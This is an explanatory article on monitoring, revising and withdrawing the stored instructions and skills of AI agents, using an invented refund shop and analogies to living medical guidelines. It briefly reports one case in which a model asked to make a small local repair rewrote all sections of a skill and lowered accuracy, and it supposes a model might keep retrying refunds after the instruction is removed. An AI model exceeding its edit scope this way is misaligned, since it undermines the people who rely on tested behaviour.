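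Living guidelines are prone to this problem. For example, every new study gives the Ottawa signal for a result that becomes significant another chance to appear by luck.

Sequential methods keep the total risk at 5% by demanding stronger evidence at each look. Two well-known rules for five looks differ in how they share out that risk:

| Look | Pocock: *p* must be below | O'Brien–Fleming: *p* must be below |
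|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

Pocock's rule makes it easier to stop early. The O'Brien–Fleming rule makes early stopping very hard but leaves the final test almost as easy to pass as an ordinary one. Both require the number of looks at the data to be planned in advance. A later method, alpha spending, removes this requirement by dividing the 5% false-positive risk according to how much of the planned data has arrived.

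Trials use such methods routinely, but researchers disagree about whether living reviews should. The case for them is that a panel may change its advice after any update, much as a trial's organisers may stop it after any interim analysis. Akl and colleagues warn that a false positive could lead to harmful advice, and that reversing it later could damage trust in the guideline. They also warn that a panel that demands overwhelming evidence loses the benefit of a living guideline.

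One argument against adjusting updated analyses is that reviewers don't control when trials appear or when research on a question ends, so they have no planned final analysis. Adjusting could also lead two teams with identical data to different verdicts because one had analysed the data more often. And a panel that uses GRADE weighs the size of the effect, its confidence interval and the certainty of the evidence, so a p-value that falls below 0.05 should not change its advice by itself. The Australian Living Evidence Consortium describes opinion as divided and reports that Cochrane's scientific committee does not recommend adjusting.

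Whether the shop corrects for repeated looks should depend on what a low p-value triggers. If it only prompts an engineer to read some traces, a false alarm wastes an hour and the shop can skip the correction. If a program automatically rewrites or suspends the instruction, the threshold works like a stopping rule in a trial, and the shop should make the correction.

### A running score for double payments

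Comparing the instruction with control runs would be a slow way to detect A's software update anyway. The shop needs to know whether double payments have become more common, which it can check after every refund. One standard method compares two possible rates, here an acceptable 1% and a harmful 10%. A double payment is ten times as likely under the second rate (0.10/0.01), while a single payment is 0.91 times as likely (0.90/0.99). The score starts at 1, and after each refund a program updates it:

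after a double payment: new score = 10 × old score

after a single payment: new score = 0.91 × old score, but never less than 1

A review starts when the score exceeds 20. One double payment raises the score to 10, and a second triggers the review if no more than 16 single payments come between them.

If the true rate is 1%, this rule gives a false alarm about once in 700 uses, or less than once a year at ten uses a week. After A's update, when the rate is 10%, the rule triggers a review after about 22 uses on average. The accounts department takes another five days to find a double payment, so the shop would start its review about three weeks after the update, with around three customers paid twice.

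The lower limit of 1 is important because the instruction has about 250 clean uses by the time of the update, counting the trial. Without the limit, those uses would have pushed the score so close to zero that it would take nearly 20 double payments to trigger a review. Scores based on an instruction's whole history are slow to react after a long clean record. MSCE's smoothed success rate, for example, would still be 0.97 after 100 more uses with ten double payments. SELM's moving average would react faster.

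### Checking an entry before each use

All of these triggers need real-world results. GitHub Copilot Memory checks an entry earlier, when an agent is about to rely on it. GitHub considered a separate background service that would remove duplicates, resolve conflicts, track abandoned branches and delete stale entries, but decided not to start with one. At GitHub's scale, the service would be complex to build and would require many costly language model calls. Agents would also still have to reconcile the entries with the current code when they read them.

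GitHub's agent instead checks an entry about a repository just before using it, on the idea that a useful fact is hard to find but easy to check. The agent opens the cited lines in the branch where it is working, which takes a few read operations and caused no significant delay in GitHub's tests. If the code contradicts the entry or the lines don't exist, GitHub encourages the agent in its prompt to store a corrected version. If the entry is accurate and proves useful, the agent stores it again, which refreshes its date.

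A timer can remove entries that nobody uses. According to GitHub's documentation for the preview version, Copilot deletes any entry after 28 days without use, and the timer may restart when an agent successfully checks and uses the entry. This keeps the memory small, but disuse is weak evidence that an entry is wrong. For example, a fact used only for an annual tax report would be deleted about eleven months before it was next needed.

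GitHub tested the system in three ways. The first test, described earlier, used planted false entries with bad citations, which a citation check catches most easily. An entry that cites the right lines but draws the wrong conclusion from them would be a harder test.

In a second test, agents filled the memory by working on old tasks, and GitHub deliberately included many entries from abandoned branches. Even with this noise, memory raised the precision of code reviews by 3% and the share of problems they found by 4%.

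The third test took place in developers' everyday work. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests (its proposed code changes) when it had memory, compared with 83% when it didn't. Positive feedback on review comments rose from 75% to 77%. Both differences are extremely unlikely to be due to chance. But the test had no group with memory and no citation check, so it doesn't show how much the check contributed. Merging is also only an indirect measure of code quality, since developers can merge code that turns out to be faulty.

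The method works only when the agent has something to look up. An instruction about a user's preference may cite a quotation from the user, and the agent can then only judge whether the preference still applies. The refund instruction could cite the shop's own payment code, with its 30-second waiting time, but an agent would find those lines unchanged because the change was in A's software, which the shop cannot read.

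### Testing what an instruction assumes

To detect changes outside the shop's own code, a monitor must identify which outside conditions the instruction depends on. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillGuard, a monitor built for this purpose. The paper starts from the observation that most changes don't matter. For example, a new version number breaks a skill that requires the old version, but not one that only mentions it in a comment.

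SkillGuard first uses fixed patterns to find references to the outside world in a skill's text, such as web addresses, software versions and configuration settings. A language model then adds assumptions that the patterns miss and marks each item as operational, if the skill depends on it, or incidental. Finally, SkillGuard tests only the operational items, either against a list of known changes or against live sources such as software registries. With the best model, a skill typically produced 22 records.

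Fan and colleagues tested SkillGuard on 880 pairs of a skill and a possible change. The change broke the skill in 281 pairs, 107 of which came from real registries and change logs. The other 599 were controls, including 250 in which a value changed without affecting the skill. SkillGuard raised no false alarms on the controls, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 0.6%. A simpler monitor that tested every value it found gave false alarms in 40% of cases.

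SkillGuard missed more, detecting 76% of the known changes with the best of five models and only 24% with the weakest. When the researchers scanned 49 real skills without a list of known changes, 22 had at least one outdated assumption. SkillGuard flagged 14, of which 12 were among the 22, so it found 55% of the outdated skills. The researchers later decided the other two flags were also correct, but they kept the original count. Nearly half of the scanned skills were out of date, which gives a rough idea of how quickly skills age.

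An alert from SkillGuard is therefore a good reason to start a review, but the absence of one doesn't show that an instruction is still valid. SkillGuard was best at detecting changed addresses and version numbers, finding all of them with the best model, and worse at detecting changes in data formats and settings. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss assumptions that only become visible when the skill runs. A's update affects an assumption of this kind. SkillGuard could extract the provider's address and software version from the refund instruction, and both might pass its checks. It would detect the change only if the instruction stated how long A keeps reference numbers and A published the new figure where a program could check it.

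The researchers treat running the skill in a complete test environment as the ideal because it also catches these changes. They don't count it as a practical alternative, since many skills have no such environment.

### When an outdated instruction does no harm

An outdated instruction doesn't always lead to a wrong action. In *Procedural Memory Under Change*, Cao (2026) gave a small language model a stored procedure for finding the cheapest shopping basket, which was to pick the lowest price in each category and add the prices up. The procedure no longer fitted the new tasks. In one task, a discount on a pair of products made the best basket cost $7, while the old procedure led to one that cost $8. The model found the $7 basket every time. Across 32 runs with four kinds of mismatch, 24 of them with a stored procedure in the prompt, it made none of the errors Cao had predicted.

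This small study used one model, ran each case once and tested short problems. In two earlier rounds, the model made three errors in 18 runs with a stored procedure and none in nine runs without one, a difference that could easily be chance. But the main result is plausible, because the prompt contained every price, quantity and discount needed to show that the old procedure no longer worked.

The refund agent, by contrast, cannot tell from its prompt or the provider's replies that A now deletes reference numbers sooner. This suggests monitoring instructions most closely when they depend on something the agent cannot observe. An instruction about reading a table needs little monitoring if the agent can see the table, but one that relies on the hidden behaviour of another company's system needs something outside the agent's own session to trigger a review.

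### Curators that look at the environment

Some systems have a separate agent, called a curator, that updates the memory after each task. It normally works from the trace, so it can repeat a mistake or preserve a fact that has since changed. In *Grounding Agent Memory*, Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026) gave the curator read-only access to the environment as well. Before it saves a lesson, the curator can run a database query or open a file to check whether the lesson is true, whether it applies more widely and whether an older entry is still valid.

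They tested this on 40 questions about a database whose tables and fields changed without notice after the 20th question:

| Memory | Questions answered correctly | Database queries per question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 8.8 |
| Full transcripts of earlier tasks | 61% | 3.0 |
| Curated from traces | 70% (± 16) | 5.6 |
| Curated with access to the database | 73% (± 5) | 4.7 |

Memory clearly helped, but the last two results overlap so much that the 3-point difference between them may be chance. Results also varied less from run to run when the curator could check its entries, which is more encouraging. Some of the stored entries show how checking helps. One memory built from traces alone still named a table that no longer existed, while a curator with access to the database had recorded the new name.

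Detecting change probably accounted for less than half of the benefit. Suresh and colleagues also used a score that gives less credit for a correct answer the more queries the agent needed. On that score, the curator with access was ahead by 0.055 per question before the database changed and by about 0.075 afterwards, so it was already writing better entries when nothing was out of date. The reported savings for the working agent also leave out the resources the curator used.

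Read-only access is a sensible safeguard, but it limits what a curator can test. In the shop, a curator could check A's payment records after each resent refund and find a reference number with two payments, perhaps days before the accounts department did. But it could not send a second request to test how A's system responds, so it would detect the problem only after the first customer had been paid twice.

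### A new model as a trigger

When a company switches its agent to a new model, it changes one of the conditions under which it tested the agent's instructions. Earlier tests showed that rules and skills can help some models much more than others.

Suresh and colleagues' results suggest that stronger models may also benefit less from memory. On a version of the database test without changes, ordinary curated memory raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 0.35 and Claude Opus 4.7's by 0.25. Opus scored higher than Sonnet without memory, but with it their scores were almost the same. Each model built its own memory, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a new model is given an older model's instructions. None of these studies followed a working library through a model upgrade.

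Even so, an upgrade should trigger a review, because it is one of the few changes a company knows about in advance and can prepare for. The review doesn't have to treat every instruction alike. The old evidence about the outside world still counts, since A's system handles a repeated request the same way whichever model sends it. But the upgrade may have changed how much an instruction helps and how the agent interprets it. For example, if the refund instruction has no stopping rule, a more persistent model might resend a refund more often than the old one did.

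Testing each instruction separately would take too many runs. The shop could first run a set of staged tasks with and without the whole library. It could then test the instructions that control payments one by one, looking for harmful actions rather than small differences in success.

### Which triggers would detect the provider's change

The shop's possible triggers differ greatly in how soon they would detect A's update:

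| Trigger | When it would detect the change |
|---|---|
| Review date one year after admission | After nine months and about 390 uses |
| Deletion after 28 days without use | Never, because the agent uses the instruction every week |
| Citation check against the shop's code | Never, because that code has not changed |
| Success rate based on closed tickets | Never, because every ticket still closes |
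| Test of stated assumptions, as in SkillGuard | Only if the instruction states the assumption and A publishes the change |
| Running score of double payments | After about three weeks |
| Read-only check of A's payment records | After the first double payment, about a week on average |
| Staged test every night | By the next morning, if A's test system has changed too |
| Announcement from A | The same day, if A makes one and someone reads it |

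If the shop relied only on the yearly review date, about 39 customers would receive two payments, at a net cost of roughly 2,300 euros. The staged test could prevent nearly all of these double payments. Each night, a program would send A's test system the same refund twice, 30 seconds apart, and check that only one payment resulted. If two payments went through, the program would pass all timed-out refunds to a person until someone had reviewed the instruction.

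To build that test, an engineer has to know that the instruction relies on A paying each reference number only once, even if the second request arrives 30 seconds after the first. The words "send it again" don't include this assumption, so someone has to add it to the instruction's record when the shop admits the instruction. The running score is also worth keeping, because double payments may one day have a cause that nobody thought to write down.

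## Revising an instruction without losing what worked

The invented shop's running score has triggered a review. Since provider A updated its software, the agent has resent 30 timed-out refunds, and three customers have received their refund twice. An engineer drafts version 2 of the instruction: "Look up the refund's status; resend only if the provider has no record of it."

This deals with the known fault, but a revision can also remove something that worked. Version 1 applies only to provider A and only to refunds of up to 40 euros. If the new text drops either limit, the agent could start resending refunds in cases nobody has tested.

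### Rewrites that lose detail

The simplest way to revise a stored text is to give a model the text and the new evidence and ask for a complete replacement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, describe how this failed in an older memory system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrote all its notes at every step. On AppWorld's everyday app tasks, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens (words or parts of words) by step 60, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and the agent's accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it reached without any notes.

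That is a single episode, chosen to illustrate the problem, but *SkillEvoReg* (2026) reports a similar one. A model had to repair a skill after a small update lowered its score. The model's instructions were to make a local change, but it saw the whole skill and no program limited its edits. It changed all 14 main sections and cut the text from 2,679 words to 1,450. The system then saved the result without testing it. Accuracy fell from 60.5% to 48.5%, because the agent failed 32 tasks that it had solved before and solved only 8 that it had failed. A program therefore has to enforce the limit on edits, because asking a model to make a small one is not enough.

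Some newer systems still replace the whole text. In *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer, one model decides what to change and another rewrites the entire document, even for a minor edit.

### How small edits go wrong

Small edits avoid sudden losses, but they can add up to a worse library. In *SKILL-KD*, Shi, Dou and colleagues (2026) studied this in a system where a weak model learns from a strong one. When the weak model fails a task, the strong model attempts it. A model in a third role compares the two attempts and writes a patch to the skill library, and the weak model tries again. The system keeps the patch only if the weak model succeeds, and stops after three unsuccessful rounds.

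This test shows that a patch works on the task that prompted it, but not that it leaves other tasks unharmed. In the edit histories, Shi and colleagues found three kinds of drift:

- **Rules bent to single cases.** A rule for reading numbers from documents first moved towards keeping units, as in "10 mg". It then moved towards dropping units that the question already stated, and moved again when a case involved currency. Each edit made sense for the latest case.
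- **Bloat.** The library for spreadsheet tasks grew to 50 rules and 2,930 words, including repairs tied to particular cells such as P6:Q6.
- **Edits that overwrite a working rule.** One spreadsheet rule explained how to calculate a bonus across income tiers. A later patch turned it into general advice to write executable code, which fixed a new failure but weakened the bonus calculation.

Their remedy is an edit history. Each entry records the change, the reason for it and a link to the runs that prompted it, and the model that edits the library can open those runs before it adds, changes or deletes a rule. They compared results on five benchmarks:

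| Library | Rules in total | Spreadsheet rules | Spreadsheet score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 0 | 0 | 9.3 | 43.5 |
| Patches without the edit history | 85 | 50 | 14.6 | 58.7 |
| Patches with the edit history | 38 | 6 | 24.3 | 66.8 |

With the history, the spreadsheet library shrank to 6 rules and 522 words and scored 9.7 points higher, though even the bloated library was better than none. The largest difference was on mathematics questions, where the score was 54.8 with the history and 27.4 without it. Bloat doesn't explain that difference, because the libraries contained four and five rules respectively. The content of the rules must have mattered more there than their number. Each score comes from a single evaluation run, so the exact differences are uncertain.

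Merging rules to prevent bloat can remove a rule that a task still needs. Chalef and colleagues describe two AppWorld tasks that looked almost the same, but one concerned songs a user had "liked and downloaded" and the other songs "liked or downloaded". Zep's compiler merged the procedures and kept only one of the two rules. In two of the nine comparisons, agents then did worse on these tasks with skills than without them.

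### How a wrong skill affects later tasks

A bad revision also influences whatever the agent learns next. *SkillFlow* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 166 tasks in 20 families. The tasks in a family share a workflow, such as updating a set of financial accounts, and get progressively harder. An agent starts each family without skills. After each task, it receives a description of what was missing or wrong and can add, revise or delete skills before the next one.

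Of the 11 models tested, six solved more tasks this way than without skills, one solved the same number and four solved fewer. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, going from 104 tasks to 118, while GPT 5.3 Codex fell from 87 to 77. The other three declines were of one task each, which could easily be chance.

Zhao and colleagues conclude from reading the traces that once a model has stored an incorrect skill, it often repeats the mistake in later tasks. Nearly every model could write skills, but the better ones also recognised and repaired bad ones. The researchers did not measure how many failures came from inherited errors, so this is an informed interpretation of the traces rather than an experimental result.

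Keeping the skill library small does not prevent a drop in performance. Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.3 Codex both ended with about one skill per family. GPT 5.3 Codex used its skills in 85% of tasks and still did worse, as one would expect if a few of those skills were wrong.

### Patches, versions and linked changes

Zhang and colleagues avoid full rewrites by storing an agent's notes as separate items, each with an identifier and counts of how often the agent found it helpful or harmful. A model proposes new or changed items, and ordinary code merges them into the list, so nothing else in the notes can change. Their system scored 7.6 points higher than Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, though the two systems also draw lessons from each run differently. On average, it took 86.9% less time to adapt than the methods they compared it with. A local patch is thus faster and safer than a rewrite, but someone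 still has to control the list's growth.

Zep Agent Skills applies the same idea to the fields of a skill. A patch can change a field only if new evidence supports the change. In the refund instruction, the procedure would change, but the fields limiting it to provider A and to 40 euros would not.

In Zep, each admitted change creates a new version that nobody can alter, and older versions remain readable. If a reviewer restores version 1, Zep saves it as version 3, so version 2 stays in the history. Anthropic's Dreams offers simpler protection by leaving its input store unchanged. Old versions take up little storage, but they only help once somebody notices that the new version is worse.

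Zep's rule of admitting related changes together or not at all also protects revisions. Suppose version 2 comes with a second instruction that explains provider A's status codes. If a reviewer approved only version 2, the agent might read "pending" as "no record" and resend a refund that was about to go through. But under this rule, one faulty change holds up the sound ones in its group.

Some evidence suggests that narrow, tested edits do little damage. Feng and colleagues checked 27 edits that EvoMoSkill had accepted to skills for single types of household chore. Eight caused a failure in at least one trial, but none caused a stable regression, where the old version succeeded and the new one failed across repeated trials. They also compared results for six types of chore after each of seven edits to a shared skill. Results were worse in only 2 of these 42 comparisons, by one task each.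 But EvoMoSkill had already rejected the edits with larger losses, so these results reflect the acceptance checks as well as the edits.

### Testing a revision on old cases

Software developers rerun a set of old cases after every change, which they call regression testing. The same method works for instructions if the tests check more than the final result. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) describes how an update can pass checks on outcomes while dropping a step it should have kept. The remedy is to add assertions about the trace (the agent must take a certain step) and negative assertions (it must never do a certain thing). In one example, an edit narrowed the conditions under which an agent checked its citations, and an assertion about the trace caught the missing check on an older case.

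The shop needs such an assertion. If a later edit removed the lookup from version 2, nine out of ten timed-out refunds would still end with exactly one payment, so a handful of old cases could easily miss the fault. An assertion that requires a lookup before every second request would catch it each time.

Chance failures mean these tests need more runs. Suppose the shop keeps 20 old cases and the agent passes each one 90% of the time. Even if an edit changes nothing, at least one case will fail in 88% of test rounds. If the shop runs every case three times and flags the edit only when a case fails all three, false alarms drop to about 2% of rounds, but the test takes 60 runs instead of 20. It would also usually miss an edit that lowers the success rate on one case from 90% to 50%, because that case would fail all three runs only one time in eight. For double payments, the shop should therefore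 flag the edit after a single failure.

Old cases can also become outdated. *Agent Skills Under Change* (2026) deals with revisions made after the environment changes, and separates the tasks affected by the change from those the skill must still handle. A revision has to fix the skill for the first group and keep it working for the second. After A's update, the old case "resend after 30 seconds, expect one payment" belongs to the first group. If the shop left it unchanged in its test set, a correct version 2 might fail for not resending.

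The tests should also cover tasks unrelated to refunds. *The Regression Tax* (2026) points out that a skill's short description stays in the agent's prompt throughout a task and can change what the agent does even if it never opens the skill. An edit to the description alone therefore needs testing too.

### Checking a skill's claims after admission

A test set covers only the cases someone put in it. *Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) keeps testing skills against new runs after admitting them. Each skill has a stated purpose, a procedure, a version number and a list of observable criteria, such as steps the agent must take and things it must not do. A program checks each run against the criteria and compares the verdict with the outcome of the task. The criteria may be too loose if the agent met them but failed the task, or too strict if it broke them but succeeded.

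In either case a model proposes a revision, which has to keep the skill's protected purpose. The system then applies the old and new criteria to stored runs. The new ones must not disagree with the outcomes more often, must not reject more of the successful runs, and must not lower the balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of successful runs accepted + share of failed runs rejected) / 2

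Ma and colleagues tested the system on ALFWorld's household chores. Without the comparison on stored runs, it made 46 revisions, nine of which worsened at least one of the three measures, and the agent succeeded in 75.0% of tasks. With the comparison, it made ten revisions and the agent succeeded in 95.3%. None of the ten worsened any measure, but the rule requires this of every revision.

The 20-point difference is more informative, but it overstates the library's contribution because the researchers were also training the agent's model. When they held the trained model fixed, it succeeded in 89.0% of tasks with the original library and 95.3% with the revised one.

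In another comparison, an agent that only added skills succeeded in 68.8% of tasks. The rate was 67.2% when the system also revised skills after failures, and 95.3% when it revised them after both failures and unexpected successes. Revisions prompted by failures mainly make criteria stricter, so a system that never examines successes is unlikely to relax a rule that has become too narrow. The shop would face this problem if it added a restriction after every double payment.

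Checking criteria against stored runs takes little work because the agent doesn't have to repeat the tasks. But this only shows that the new criteria describe past runs better. The shop would still need new runs to learn whether the agent acts better with the new text.

### Keeping rejected edits

A model that sees only the current skill library may propose the same bad edit again. *WikiSkill* (2026) restores the last accepted skills after rejecting an edit, but never rolls back its log. For each proposal, the log records the skill concerned, the exact change in wording, the test score and the decision.

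Zep records why a proposal failed, for instance because a scanner, a person or an evaluation rejected it. The model that drafts changes sees a short history of these failures but can't use it as evidence for a new claim. The history takes up some space in the prompt and can lead the model to avoid an edit that has since become right. If provider B started to recognise repeated requests, an old rejection of "resend with B" would no longer apply. The log should therefore include the reason for each rejection and its date.

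The shop's engineer first considered a smaller change, which was to resend after 15 seconds, while A still keeps the reference number. The engineer rejected it because A could shorten that period again without notice. Without a record of that reason, a model might propose the same change next month.

### Maintaining the whole library

Patching skills one at a time can leave duplicates and mismatches between skills. *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) presents a program that maintains the whole skill library before agents use it. The program can merge duplicates, repair or retire skills, add a missing check on a skill's output, or add a step that converts one skill's output into the form another expects. It uses simple rules and almost no language model calls, so a pass over 2,000 skills takes less than a second.

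With a library of 200 real skills, six of seven other agents improved by only 0.5 to 2.9 points, and the seventh stayed the same. Most of these gains are small enough to be due to chance. Song and colleagues report that their own agent led by about 30 points in large libraries full of planted defects, but the rival agents in that test lacked task details they had received in an earlier one. With 200 skills, losing those details had already lowered the best rival's score from 70.6% to 51.0%.

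The program finds duplicates by looking for identical content. It would not have merged the 50 spreadsheet rules, since they mention different cells, but it would not have confused "and" with "or" either. It suits routine cleaning, but someone still has to read the cases behind similar rules before merging them.

### Version labels in living guidelines

*Living guidelines* (Schünemann, 2023) gives an example of how to report the review of a single recommendation so that readers can see whether it has changed. The recommendation appears with its strength and certainty. Below it, the developers give the date up to which they have searched for evidence, and state whether they modified the recommendation at the last review and whether this is the latest version. If it isn't, they link to the latest version.

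The label "unmodified" is useful because it shows that someone examined the new evidence and decided against a change. Without it, readers can't distinguish advice that people reviewed and kept from advice they forgot. Calling a document "living" doesn't guarantee that anyone keeps checking it, since Schünemann reports that only 32 of 76 living systematic reviews had been through more than one update.

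A file in an agent's memory usually shows when someone last edited it. The shop could add the date of the last evidence check and a label of "new", "updated" or "no change". A reviewer could then find the instructions that nobody has checked since A's update. The link to the latest version is useful when people copy instructions. In Zep, a person can publish a skill to another team's library as a separate copy, and a team with version 1 would need to know that version 2 exists.

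### Which evidence counts for version 2

The shop's note for the new version could look like this:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Refund timeouts, version 2 |
| Text | "Look up the refund's status; resend only if the provider has no record of it." |
| Label | Updated; replaces "If a refund times out, send it again" |
| Reason | Three double payments in 30 uses after A's software update |
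| Kept from version 1 | Provider A only; refunds of up to 40 euros |
| Added limit | If the lookup fails, pass the ticket to a person |
| Assumption | A's records show a completed payment within 30 seconds |
| Rejected alternative | Resend after 15 seconds; A could shorten the period again |
| Evidence checked up to | 2 March |
| Status | Latest version; supervised use only |

Version 1 has 280 recorded uses, counting the supervised trial, and 277 of them had good results. If version 2 inherited them all, MSCE's smoothed success rate would be 0.99 before the agent had used the new text once. Starting again from zero would be wasteful, because some of the old cases tested a step that version 2 still contains. The shop should instead ask what each group of cases shows about the new procedure:

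| Evidence from version 1 | What it shows about version 2 |
|---|---|
| 120 supervised cases with A | A person looked up every refund, so these cases test the lookup, though not at the moment when the agent will use it |
| 130 unsupervised uses before the update | Customers received their money after a resend, but nobody tested the lookup |
| 30 uses after the update | The three double payments are cases that version 2 must handle correctly; the other 27 don't test the lookup |
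| 10 supervised cases with B | The lookup found all five completed payments, which is a reason to test version 2 with B but not to use it there yet |

Zep makes this sorting easier because it links every use to the version the agent read. In GRADE's terms, the 120 supervised cases are indirect evidence, since they come from A's old software and the person may have looked up the refund several minutes after the timeout. The agent will look after 30 seconds, so if A takes two minutes to record a payment, the agent will find nothing and pay the customer again.

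The shop can test this directly on A's test system. In the 120 supervised cases, only about 12 refunds had already gone through, and only those could reveal a slow record. On the test system, the engineer can stage 12 completed payments, hide A's reply and look up each payment after 30 seconds. If all 12 appear, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 25% on the share of completed payments that the lookup misses. Since the payment has gone through in about one timeout in ten, at most about 2.5% of uses would lead to a double payment, which is the shop's break-even point. The 12 staged tests therefore provide as much information about this risk as 120 ordinary timeouts, provided that A's test system records payments as slowly as the real one.

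## Withdrawing an instruction

Version 2 of the invented refund instruction has passed its staged tests, and the shop's agent now looks up each timed-out refund before it sends another request. At some point the shop will have to stop using this version too. There are four different grounds for withdrawing an instruction, and each calls for its own evidence:

| Ground | Evidence for it | What to do |
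|---|---|---|
| It harms | A few verified cases of serious harm | Suspend it at once, then investigate |
| It does not help | A comparison with control runs | Archive it after the comparison; there is no hurry |
| The world has changed | An announcement or a failed staged test | Suspend or replace it the same day |
| Nobody uses it | A usage log, and a judgment of how often anyone should need it | Archive it if the need has gone |

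Many agent systems give all four the same label, "retired" or "archived", so a later reviewer can't tell whether it is safe to restore the instruction. A reviewer could restore an unused instruction immediately, but one that caused customers to be paid twice should stay withdrawn until someone has fixed it.

### How often medicine reverses itself

A medical reversal occurs when a trial shows that an established practice is no better than an older or simpler one. *A decade of reversal* (2013) reviewed articles published in one leading journal from 2001 to 2010. Of the 363 that tested an established practice, 146 (40%) reversed it, 138 (38%) reaffirmed it, and 79 were inconclusive.

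Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, extended the search to later years and two more journals. They found 396 reversals among 3,017 randomised trials, or 13%. This share was lower partly because 1,373 of the trials tested new practices and so could not be reversals. Among the 1,644 trials of established practices, the share was 24%.

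Researchers tend to test the practices they already doubt, so neither percentage measures the share of all medical practice that is wrong. A single trial can also be mistaken, so Herrera-Perez and colleagues looked for a systematic review of each practice and dropped 19 supposed reversals that a review contradicted. Of the remaining 396, reviews confirmed 209 and were inconclusive on 109, and 78 had no review.

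A medical practice that is later reversed may have been harmful or merely useless. Stroke patients used to wear long compression stockings to prevent blood clots in their legs. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, clots formed in 10% of those with stockings and 10.5% of those without. Adverse events such as skin damage affected 5% of those with stockings and 1% of those without. Other practices fail only for some patients. Two common antidepressants worked no better than a placebo in people with Alzheimer's disease, but that is no reason to stop giving them to other patients.

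Norton and Chambers (2020), in *Unpacking the complexities of de-implementing inappropriate health interventions*, distinguish four ways to act on such findings. An organisation can remove a practice, replace it with a better one, use it less often or less intensively, or restrict it to certain patients or settings. The same options exist for instructions. When the shop limited resending to provider A, it restricted the instruction without withdrawing it.

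### Why bad advice stays in use

Doctors can be much slower to abandon a practice than to adopt it. In 2001 a trial in Leuven, Belgium, found that keeping surgical intensive care patients' blood sugar between 80 and 110 mg/dL led to fewer deaths. Critical care organisations then pushed for this "tight control" in medical units too, according to NEJM Journal Watch. In 2009 NICE-SUGAR, a larger trial, found that tight control led to more deaths and episodes of dangerously low blood sugar.

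Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control in Adult Intensive Care*, measured how US hospitals responded to the Leuven and NICE-SUGAR trials, using records of 353,464 patients in 113 intensive care units from 2001 to 2012. Before the Leuven trial, 17.2% of patients had blood sugar in the tight range. That share grew by a relative 1.7% every quarter after the trial, then did not change after NICE-SUGAR. Episodes of low blood sugar fell by 22% immediately after NICE-SUGAR and then levelled off, so doctors may have guarded against the most visible harm without giving up tight control. The study used each patient's most extreme reading on the first day, which is only an indirect sign of the level doctors were aiming for.

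Intensive care units in Australia and New Zealand had much less to undo because, according to *Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand*, they had never adopted tight control, despite the recommendations of the time. A commentary summarised in ACP's *ICUs were faster to adopt tight glycemic control than to deadopt it* (2015) advised hospitals to phase in new practices gradually and wait for confirmation where they can. Testing an agent's instructions in narrow, supervised trials follows the same advice.

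Publishing the evidence is rarely enough to end a practice. *The De-adoption of Low-value Clinical Practices in Adult Critical Care Medicine* (Niven, 2015) reviewed 109 publications and found that the most common approach, waiting for published research to spread, was also the least successful. *The slow de‐implementation of non‐evidence‐based treatments in low back pain hospital care* reports that Dutch hospitals took several decades to cut back five treatments for low back pain that lacked good evidence.

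Norton and Chambers describe some of the obstacles. Patients worry about missing a diagnosis, doctors fear lawsuits, and hospitals may lose income. An agent has none of these reasons to resist, and a program can remove a skill from a shared library in a second.

Deleting a harmful instruction may not be enough, however. Another team may have its own copy of the skill. If the agent read the skill while writing others, those may repeat its mistakes, as in Shang and colleagues' experiment. Removing the words "send it again" also doesn't forbid the agent to resend a refund. A model that tends to retry failed requests may keep doing so, and the shop should therefore replace a harmful instruction with an explicit prohibition.

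### Ending updates is not withdrawing advice

In living systematic reviews, "retirement" means something different. A review team that retires a living review stops updating it, but the review remains available and its conclusions may still be sound. In *Proposed triggers for retiring a living systematic review*, Murad and colleagues (2023) suggest doing this in any of four situations:

- The evidence has become conclusive for the outcomes that matter to a decision, judged mainly by its GRADE certainty.
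- The question matters less to patients, doctors, policymakers and researchers.
- No new studies are likely to appear.
- The team has run out of resources.

A team can stop updating an answer because the evidence is conclusive and the answer is reliable. It can also stop because it has run out of money, which has no bearing on whether the answer is right. Only a loss of relevance suggests that the advice may no longer be needed.

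*A living critical interpretive synthesis to yield a framework* (Mansilla, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that only 22 of 208 publications on living reviews discussed when to stop updating them. Some teams set a date in advance. According to *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive*, the BMJ gives a living review two years, after which the journal's editors and the review's authors reassess whether it is still needed. Under the reporting guidance in *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)*, teams should publish their plan for stopping, so that readers know when to expect no more updates.

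An instruction library also needs to distinguish settled instructions from retired ones. The shop's instruction to pass a timed-out refund to a person is simple and safe, so the shop could reasonably stop reviewing it on a schedule. It should label the instruction "settled, no regular reviews" and leave it in use. If the label were "retired", a program might remove the instruction from the agent's library. The shop should also keep event triggers on for settled instructions, since a change of payment provider can make another review necessary.

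### Hermes's Curator: withdrawal by timer

The Curator, the maintenance program in Hermes Agent, withdraws unused skills. It runs when at least seven days have passed since its last run and the agent has been idle for two hours. It uses ordinary code rather than a language model to mark a skill as stale after a period of disuse and move it to an archive folder after a longer period.

Nous Research's documentation gives two sets of figures for these periods. The current defaults are 14 days for stale and 30 for archived, but a later passage still gives 30 and 90 days. The longer periods come from the original design, which teknium1 (2026) proposed in April in *feat(curator): background skill maintenance (issue #7816)*. Nous Research's earlier documentation used them throughout. An update in late April wrote the defaults at that time into users' settings files, so older installations may still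 have 30 and 90. Users can check their own settings file to see which periods apply.

Several safeguards limit what the timer can do:

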